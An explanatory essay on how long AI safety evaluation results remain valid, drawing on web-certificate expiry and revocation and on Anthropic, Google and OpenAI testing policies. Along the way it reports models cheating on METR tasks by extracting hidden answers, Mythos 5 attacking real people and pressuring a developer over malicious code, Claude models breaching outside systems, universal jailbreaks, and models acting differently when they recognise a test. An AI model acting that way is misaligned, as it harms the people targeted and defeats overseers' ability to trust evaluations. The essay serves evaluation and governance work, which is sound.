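# How long an AI safety evaluation result should stay valid: expiry dates, revocation and the lessons of web certificates

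## What does a safety evaluation result claim, and for how long?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. Developers test their own models, usually before release, and government institutes and specialist firms run evaluations too. Companies cite the findings when they release a model, and regulators, customers and insurers may keep relying on them for months. There is no settled view on whether the findings should have an expiry date, be open to withdrawal, or both.

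In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete an attack on a simulated network called "Cooling Tower" (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). The simulation centres on operational technology, the computers that run industrial machinery. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Both reports were accurate, but between them AISI had received a newer checkpoint, a later saved state of the same model under the same name.

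An evaluation result consists of a finding about what an AI system can or will do and the conditions under which evaluators tested it. For example, the claim "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower", stated without those conditions, stopped being true within weeks.

### The conditions behind a result

The model version is only one of these conditions. The model could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt, and its performance on AISI's simulated networks was still improving at that limit. A higher limit might have changed the April result, even with the same model.

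An evaluation result also depends heavily on the scaffold, the software, tools, prompts and memory around a model that let it act on tasks. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, report that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, in a benchmark of software flaws. With a new scaffold built by a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

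Building a better scaffold is one form of elicitation, which means evaluators' efforts to bring out a model's full abilities. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure. If a score is still rising as the budget increases, OpenAI wants evaluators to report it as a lower bound.

Safeguards are the filters, monitors and blocking systems that a developer puts around a model, and an evaluation result can change completely depending on whether they are on. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the finding does not describe the products the public uses.

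A result also depends on the threat model, a description of who could cause harm with or through a system, and by what steps. In the April tests, the imagined attacker already had access to the network and was directing the model. There were no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The model's failure on Cooling Tower is also weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network.

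Even the scoring rule can determine the result. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to estimate the length of software task, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 if they counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

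A result that states its conditions is clumsy to read but hard to misuse. AISI gives a good example when it states that, in its own setup and with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, as long as those tasks resemble the ones in AISI's test suite.

### Capability, safeguards and tendencies

Evaluators make claims about what a system can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it tends to behave. There is no reason to expect these claims to stay valid for the same length of time.

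*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports one philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it tried. A success in testing is therefore strong evidence of a capability. Barnett and Thiergart call it a lower bound, because the system can do at least this much, and later discoveries will not overturn the finding while the model stays the same. A failure is much weaker evidence that a capability is absent, because no method can show that the evaluators got the best out of the model. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular wrote that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Someone with a better scaffold could overturn that finding next month. This is a problem for safety because reassurance nearly always rests on failures, which hold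 up less well over time than successes.

A claim about safeguards holds only against the attacks that evaluators tried. OpenAI reports that when AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts used a coding agent to build a custom attack scaffold and found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that got forbidden cyber content out of the model for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. An earlier favourable result from simpler prompting would then have been out of date, even though the model had not changed. If the developer later blocks the pattern, the unfavourable result goes out of date too. Safeguard claims probably age fastest, because attackers and developers are both working to change the result.

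Behavioural tendencies, or propensities, are harder to evaluate. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes unsafe propensities as tendencies that emerge without explicit teaching and conflict with a model's intended use or safety standards. It tests dishonesty as an example. Further training can shift a tendency, which would be reason enough to retest. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, in which case the result may be wrong from the start.

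*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) defines the differential as ED = P_T − P_D, where P_T is the rate of some bad behaviour under test and P_D is its rate in deployment. A developer wants to claim that P_D is no higher than a threshold τ. Since P_D = P_T − ED, the claim fails whenever ED is below P_T − τ. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests and the threshold is 10%, so the claim fails if ED is below −0.05. If test conditions suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, ED is −0.20 and the true rate in deployment is 25%, which is above the threshold even though the model passed the test. When nobody can estimate ED, the paper's default is to leave the claim undetermined.

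There is already some evidence for this worry. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform on purpose, and the model still answered correctly. But OpenAI notes that the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness of an alignment test in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison cases. OpenAI's playbook leaves how to evaluate propensities as an open problem. METR says it might become more worried if future models misbehave much less where evaluators can see, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. When the accuracy of a finding of good behaviour is already in doubt on the day of the test, it is hard to say how quickly the finding goes out of date.

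### The argument built on the results

No single result shows that a system is safe. The document meant to show this is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers in industries like this one maintain a safety case from the start of development until they decommission the system. The paper criticises safety cases for frontier AI for concentrating on deployment instead.

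Google DeepMind's published case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how results enter such an argument. The company argues that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and enough awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro falls short on at least one of these, so the company concludes that it cannot cause that harm. If the premise is right, a shortfall in either ability is enough, so the argument could survive the loss of one finding as long as the other held. A case that needed all its findings would fail if any one of them were lost.

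Six outside reviewers spent three months on this safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they point out that situational awareness is also useful in a commercial product, so the developer will be trying to increase one of the abilities whose absence the argument relies on. They recommend asking for a justified period of validity and say the case should explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

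### Expiry, revocation and triggers

A driving licence illustrates how reliance can end. It expires on its printed date, however well the holder drives. Expiry is the end of validity on a date fixed in advance, with no further action by anyone. Revocation is the withdrawal of a result or certificate before its expiry date by someone's decision, as when a court bans a driver. In many countries, a driver who has a seizure must tell the licensing authority, which then reviews whether that person may drive. The seizure is an invalidation trigger, a named event after which a result needs review or people may no longer rely on it. Relying parties are the people or systems that act on a result or certificate. For a driving licence, these include police officers, car hire desks and insurers.

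A driving licence expires even if nobody is checking on the driver, but good drivers who forget to renew also lose theirs. Revocation works only if someone learns of the offence and the car hire desk checks whether the licence is still valid. A trigger such as a seizure is useless if the driver doesn't report it.

The web has used expiry dates and revocation at enormous scale since the 1990s. A web certificate is a small signed file that a website presents when a browser connects securely to it. An organisation called a certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the site's domain name. By signing it, the authority vouches that a particular cryptographic key belongs with that name, but usually not that the site's owner is honest. The relying party is the browser, acting for the person who uses it. Every certificate contains the dates on which its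 validity starts and ends, and browsers show a warning when a certificate is out of date. An authority can also revoke a certificate early, for instance after a thief copies the key, though getting that news to browsers proved difficult.

### Does time alone end a result?

One view is that the passage of time alone does not invalidate an evaluation result. The essay *Version Drift* argues that an evaluation loses its usefulness when the tested system and the current one "stop being demonstrably equivalent". A result for a data-extraction tool with a fixed model, prompt and data source might stay valid for a long time, while a consumer assistant with live search and shifting policies would need frequent retests. On this view, monthly reruns for their own sake are just paperwork. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) similarly argues that an old research finding is still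 evidence about the system tested, but supports a narrower range of conclusions over time. A ranking of models may be out of date after the next release, while a finding about students' trust in AI may hold for years.

The other camp wants reliance on a result to end unless someone shows that the result still holds. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, takes this principle from aviation, where engineers must qualify the software tools they use in certification. If a tool's operating environment changes, its qualification lapses unless the applicant demonstrates that the new environment is equivalent. Zietsman wants the documents that govern AI systems to work the same way and also to be revalidated at a fixed interval. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) goes further and says that evidence can lose relevance over time even when the system has not degraded, because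 users adapt and the world around it changes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to state the conditions under which they are valid and to lapse automatically when key assumptions fail.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because *Version Drift* also calls for someone to demonstrate continuity before relying on an old result. The aviation rule sets no time limit, so engineers can reuse a tool of any age without requalifying it if the version, requirements and environment are the same. Aviation therefore supports Zietsman on who must prove what, but offers much less support for the fixed interval.

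A rule that a result expires when the system changes depends on what counts as "the system". GPT-4 Turbo did not change between the 5% score and the 71% score, so someone who counts only the model will conclude that the tested system and the current one were identical, and will miss the danger. If the system also includes the tools available to attackers, almost every system changes every month, and the rule works much like a fixed expiry date.

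The other difficulty is that relying parties often cannot tell whether anything has changed. In Iacono's non-random sample of 40 research papers and reports, only seven identified the exact model version tested. If nobody can check for changes, a rule that keeps results valid until someone finds one lets people go on relying on results that are no longer true. But if results lapse by default, each lapse calls for testers and time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most safety evaluations. It also reports that Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

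*Version Drift* and *The AI Evaluability Gap* disagree most about a frozen model in an unchanged scaffold that was tested two years ago and has had no reported incidents. *Version Drift* would keep the result valid for its original use. *The AI Evaluability Gap* would require renewal at an interval based on the measured rate at which that class of evidence decays. Iacono does not estimate a universal rate of decay, and says the proposed ranking of claims by sensitivity has not yet been validated as an expiry schedule.

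## What makes a result go out of date?

A common view is that an evaluation result stays valid as long as the model doesn't change, which means until its next update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a developer trains a model, freezes it so that its weights (the numbers that training produces) no longer change, then evaluates and deploys it.

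Freezing a model protects a result from changes to the model, but not from better tools, cheaper computing, new attacks or mistakes in the test.

### One model and the next

A stronger new model does not make an old result go out of date. One example comes from Zero Energy, an AISI network that went through a security design review and contains no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12.

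The Astra models' success does not make the finding about Sol any less true, because the finding described only Sol. Reading it as a statement about a model line, the series of models that a developer releases one after another, is a mistake. The result could still go out of date if someone overturned it by giving Sol a better scaffold or a larger budget.

AISI's forecast did go out of date. It had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", as Shanklin reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of Lab-Bench, a set of biology tasks released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with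 internet access.

An old result is also a poor guide to how much the next model's results will change, or in which direction. Irregular compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra on individual cyber tasks and found much smaller differences than Zero Energy suggests. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Scores this close to 100% leave little room to show a gain. Safeguards improved too. OpenAI reports that Sol refused 59% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests and Astra refused 91.5%. Anyone who applied Sol's results to Astra would have underestimated both its capabilities, which would make it look safer than it was, and its refusal rate, which would make it look less safe.

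OpenAI did not carry Sol's results over to Astra. It had rated Sol "High" for cyber risk, one level below "Critical". A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. While Astra was still in preparation, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model would reach the Critical level. An expiry date on Sol's rating would have added nothing, because the protection came from testing Astra.

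### The model changes under the same name

A model can change quickly without changing its name. AISI's April finding about Mythos Preview no longer held for the checkpoint it tested in May, and AISI concluded that capability jumps do not always require a new release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that some published benchmark scores for Mythos Preview came from the earlier version, whose cyber abilities were very close to those of GPT-5.5. Participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing received the stronger April version. People who argued that Mythos Preview was nothing special therefore had accurate results, but for a version the participants were not using.

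When software calls a model over the internet, a test result can go out of date whenever the provider updates the model. *Version Drift* explains that Google's "latest" names point to the newest release, while OpenAI and Anthropic offer names that stay tied to one dated version. A customer who tested "latest" in March may be using a different release in June without changing any code.

Even a fixed version name does not last for ever, because providers retire old models. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell from a recording that a speaker was a child. On half-minute clips of children aged 8 to 11, OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview wrongly put the speaker over 13 in only 2.5% of its valid answers. Halfway through the study, in May 2026, OpenAI retired that model and replaced it with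 gpt-audio. On recordings of younger children, the new model refused all 924 requests to say whether the speaker was over 13, with no warning and no error code.

The comparison is complicated because the old model had also refused 94% of those questions on the scripted clips that both models received, and the researchers could not rule out a fault in how the audio reached the new one. Either way, the earlier 2.5% figure was useless for the new model, because a product's error rate on these recordings would be 0% if it treated every refusal as a sign of a child and 100% if it treated every refusal as a sign of an adult.

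A model that learned during deployment would change without a new version to mark when its test results might be out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant whose weights change as people use it. Most users who argue with a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less. An earlier test of its refusals then no longer describes the current model, even though nobody has attacked it or released an update. Memory features and document search are different because they don't change the weights. In January 2026, the Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not yet arrived for frontier models.

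### The system around the model changes

AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. When evaluators set a fixed token limit, the agent is most likely to run out on the longest tasks, and it then fails tasks that it might have finished with more tokens.

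AISI tested the same models while changing only the token budget, and measured the length of cyber task, in a human expert's working time, that each model could complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

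In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI illustrates the effect of a larger budget with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, an increase that could be enough to cross a danger threshold. As token prices fall, attackers can afford larger budgets, so a result obtained with a small budget can go out of date even if the model has not changed.

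The effect is much weaker in some fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models large budgets on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with summaries of earlier work to save space and repeated chances to submit an answer. They compared the scores with those at the budgets that evaluators normally use:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
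|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Software tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Gains in software were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. The HealthBench result is more striking, since a budget about 600 times larger produced almost no gain. Gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points without it.

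If extra tokens stop improving a model's performance at some point, evaluators could test beyond that point and not worry that cheaper computing will make the result out of date. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found such a plateau for every period of model releases it examined, though at larger budgets for newer models. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found none in its simulated attacks. McFadyen and colleagues' data fall between these two findings, but all ten models they covered on AISI's shorter cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. At least for cyber results, evaluators often cannot yet say that they have tested with enough tokens.

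A different scaffold can change a score as much as a larger budget can. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing only the scaffold could shift GPT-4o's score on a customer-service benchmark by 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. That test ran only 15 tasks, once each, so chance could account for much of the difference.

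How much the scaffold affects a result depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured whether different scaffolds rank the same models in the same order. It estimated agreement at 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement, with wide uncertainty around both estimates.

Scaffolds can also change how safely a model behaves. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds. On average, the choice of scaffold hardly mattered, explaining 0.5% of the variation in results. But one scaffold, which splits a task into parts and merges the answers, made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A company that changes its product's scaffold therefore cannot predict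 the effect from another model's results or from an average.

Developers make some of these changes themselves. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentions adding web search, allowing longer inputs and letting customers train the model further. Other changes come from outsiders who publish new agent software or new ways to draw out a model's abilities. A developer knows when it has changed its own product, but may not know what an attacker has built.

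### People learn about new threats

OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods, which helps make sure that old vulnerabilities stay fixed. Such a test cannot include a jailbreak that nobody has found yet. When someone finds one, the estimate of the safeguard's strength changes, even though the safeguard was already vulnerable.

Sometimes a result goes out of date because people discover a route to harm that the threat model left out. In July 2026, AISI was running a routine security challenge for AI agents that had internet access and some safety filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations online. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model tried to pressure a real software developer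 into approving malicious code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour.

Cyber evaluations mostly test whether a malicious user could use a model to cause harm. Here, the harm began inside the test, without a malicious user. Earlier findings about misuse were still as valid as before, but a safety case that covered only misuse by customers was now incomplete.

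Such news can arrive late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and announced on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in three incidents. In August it found transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no more cases of similar severity.

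The count of three lasted only a few weeks, but the fourth incident had been in the records for about seven months. Anyone who judged that early model in the meantime lacked a highly relevant fact, though neither the model nor the transcripts had changed.

### The test turns out to be flawed

A result from a flawed test is wrong from the start. To a relying party, though, the discovery of the flaw looks much the same as the result going out of date, because a result that seemed sound can no longer be used.

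Weak elicitation is one such flaw, though it can be hard to separate from progress in scaffolds. The test was weak if a better scaffold already existed and the evaluators did not try it, but they did nothing wrong if someone invented it six months later. Evaluators may also accept a weak setup on purpose. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time, because without the limit recent models succeed too often for it to calculate a task length. AISI acknowledges that this understates what the models can do, so the figures are useful for comparing models but misleading when quoted as reassurance about safety.

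Ordinary software faults can do more damage than any of this. In the study of children's voices, a software library encoded each recording twice, so Google's Gemini received an unreadable string of characters. Stewart and colleagues found that the model still answered confidently for 70 of 84 clips and described young children as having mature adult voices. Its average age estimate was 36.8 years, while the children's average age was 7.4. After a library update, its estimate for one seven-year-old fell from 48 to 7. The researchers had spent months checking background noise and recording quality, but those checks could not have found the fault because they all used the broken library.

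Question format can also affect the result. Gringras found that switching the same safety questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. The two formats are scored differently, so the gap reflects the measurement rather than the model's behaviour.

Contamination means test material has leaked into a model's training or its scaffold, so the score partly measures memory. This would produce a false alarm on a test of dangerous abilities and false reassurance on a test of good behaviour. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports other researchers' finding that worked examples in an official scaffold overlapped with the benchmark's test questions.

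GPT-6 Astra's results show how hard it is to prove contamination. OpenAI reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. On a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, it scored 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have seen some of the older vulnerabilities during training, or the newer ones may have been harder. Either way, the 100% is a poor guide to how the model handles newly discovered flaws, and a test that a model has completely solved cannot measure any further improvement.

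### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, is the flaw that evaluators find hardest to fix. A model can recognise a test without acting on it, however. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which come from tools that examine the model's internal states. A judge found evidence that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how the model's behaviour changed, in which direction or by how much.

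A relying party needs to know the difference between a model's bad behaviour in tests and in deployment. A model could recognise every test and still behave exactly as it does in ordinary use. In the terms of *The Evaluation Differential*, the difference would then be zero, and the result would be fine. The 43% figure therefore does not by itself show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse outside tests, but it makes good behaviour in the tests weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere until someone measures the difference.

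XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. An improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, but if the models behaved better because they were aware of the evaluation, much of the improvement could disappear outside the test.

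A developer may want to excuse bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in other companies' models, and recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation. Good behaviour in a test therefore needs more support than bad behaviour does.

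Models' awareness of being tested makes the test method go out of date. It does not age an existing result in the usual sense, because a fixed model does not become more aware of a past test over time. But behavioural tests that were useful for one generation of models may be much less useful for the next. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern, in which many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

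### What freezing can and cannot do

Freezing the weights rules out further training, silent replacement and learning during deployment. If the developer also freezes the scaffold, prompts and tools, a finding about how the product ordinarily behaves stays valid longer, because the kind of shift that Gringras measured can no longer happen by accident. Answers may still vary between runs, but repeated trials can account for this variation.

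None of this restrains an attacker who can send requests to the model from their own scaffold, with as many tokens as they can afford. It also doesn't stop people from discovering a new jailbreak, or repair a faulty test. So even though a frozen model stays the same, its evaluation can stop being a valid answer to what people usually want to know, which is whether the model is still unable to cause a particular harm.

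If a model was frozen two years ago, the finding that it cannot do something is probably less reliable now, because scaffolds have improved and tokens have become cheaper. The finding may also matter less, because an attacker could well have a stronger model by now. A relying party would need to know about both effects before deciding whether a retest was worth the money.

The speeds below come mostly from single cases, so they are only a rough guide.

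| Cause | Who can notice it | Typical speed | Does it survive freezing the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training under the same name | The developer; outsiders only if someone tells them or they repeat the test | Weeks, for Mythos Preview | No |
| Replacement by a different model | The provider; customers who rerun old tests | Immediate on the day of the switch | No, but a provider can end the freeze by retiring the model |
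| Learning during deployment | The developer, if it logs the updates | Continuous in theory; no measured frontier case | No |
| More computing per task | Anyone with access to the model and enough money | Immediate if the larger budget is already affordable; otherwise as prices fall | Yes |
| New scaffold or tools | The developer, for its own product; often nobody, for an attacker's | Immediate once someone builds and uses them | Yes, except in a product whose scaffold is also frozen |
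| New jailbreak or route to harm | Attackers, outside testers or incident investigators | Sudden, though news can take months to emerge | Yes |
| Faulty or contaminated test | The evaluators, or someone who repeats the test by another method | Wrong from the first day; discovery can take months | Yes |
| Model recognises the test | Evaluators who can examine its reasoning or internal states | Present from the first day; effect on behaviour often unknown | Yes |

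## How long are results treated as valid today?

Time limits in company policies and in law range from three months to five years. Nearly all of them are deadlines for a developer to test or report again, and the old result stays in use if the developer is late. A certificate under the EU's AI Act is the clearest exception, because it expires on a fixed date.

### Anthropic's interval

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The first version, from September 2023, required the company to test for dangerous capabilities every three months and after each fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute counts both the computing used in training and improvements in how efficiently developers use it. The three-month limit covered progress that this measure misses, such as better fine-tuning and tools. The policy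 also called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a danger threshold.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It said its teams had used the delay to refine their elicitation and that this improved the evaluations. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company made the change because the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

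Since February 2026, the policy's main deadline has applied to Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models and cover safeguards as well as capabilities. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version when it updated its policy page on December 2. It commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date at most 30 days before publication. It includes every model available to the public on that date. It also includes internal models if Anthropic has decided that they pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automating research, than the models in earlier reports.

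Anthropic used the whole 30 days for its latest report, which it published on August 14 with a coverage date of July 15 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The next one is due by mid-February 2027, when the newest complete account of the company's risks could be seven months old.

Anthropic introduced the coverage date in version 3.4 because it wanted the reports to be thorough and to stay applicable for several months, and last-minute changes were hard to include to that standard. The tradeoff is the same as in 2024, with reports somewhat less up to date but of higher quality. The commentator thezvi remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month now seems like a long time.

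Separate analyses of individual models are meant to cover the period between reports. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater misalignment or research-automation risks than those models. Its staff may have been using the model for some time before Anthropic makes that determination.

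Changes to safeguards have a looser deadline. If Anthropic departs from the protections described in one Risk Report, it will generally disclose this in a later one. In a serious example from the August report, Constantin writes, filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors, and Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. This was close to a revocation, since the company withdrew part of an earlier finding after learning that it was wrong. But the correction came in a scheduled report about six months after the original, and until then anyone using the February verdict was relying on a stale result.

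### What the missed deadline shows

A sceptic would say that a company keeps to an expiry date it set itself only until the date becomes inconvenient. Anthropic set the deadline, missed it, decided that the delay posed minimal risk, and then doubled the interval, all without needing any outsider to agree.

The delay can also be read more favourably. Without a written deadline, nobody outside the company would have known that the tests were late, or why. The delay was three days, about 3% of a three-month interval. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so if the extra days did improve the elicitation, finishing on time would have been more dangerous. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, took a similar view of the policy's 2026 rewrite. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but worries that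 other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

It is hard to learn much from a three-day delay, which might justify a few days' grace but not another three months. The case for the longer interval therefore depends on Anthropic's other argument, that constant testing takes time away from good testing. This is plausible, but it concerns the evaluators' workload rather than how quickly the models were changing.

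In the same review, Anthropic admitted two other problems that matter more than the overrun. Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict buffers with its techniques. The new policy dropped the sixfold figure. The buffer had been the reason to think a result would stay valid until the next test, so without it there was little basis for a testing interval of either three or six months.

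### Google and OpenAI rely on triggers

Google DeepMind also started with a fixed interval. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, the company aimed to evaluate its models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, has no fixed interval for retesting a model.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, the abilities at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. Google fully assesses a new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It considers another full assessment for a later version of the model if that version has meaningful new abilities or materially better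 performance, and if Google also believes the change could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

To find out whether a version has changed that much, Google examines various checkpoints after a round of further training. It considers the model's origin, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. It may also run light versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. Google uses this check to decide whether to run a full evaluation, which takes more work.

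Google also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels. A model that reaches one might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so Google then studies how close the model is and plans a response. An alert threshold therefore depends on a forecast of how far capabilities will rise between assessments, even though the framework gives no date for the next one. If rapid progress makes the safety buffer look inadequate, Google may test more often or change the thresholds.

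When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google may decide that it is still far from the critical level, and may respond in part by updating the threshold. That would be sensible if the threshold was too cautious, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Google had changed it for that reason or just because a model had reached it.

OpenAI has made a similar change. Its first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version dropped this and instead lists the kinds of deployment that need an assessment, including every new frontier model OpenAI plans to release and smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. OpenAI must also reassess an existing model if a significant change in its deployment, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights, means the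 earlier report on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies.

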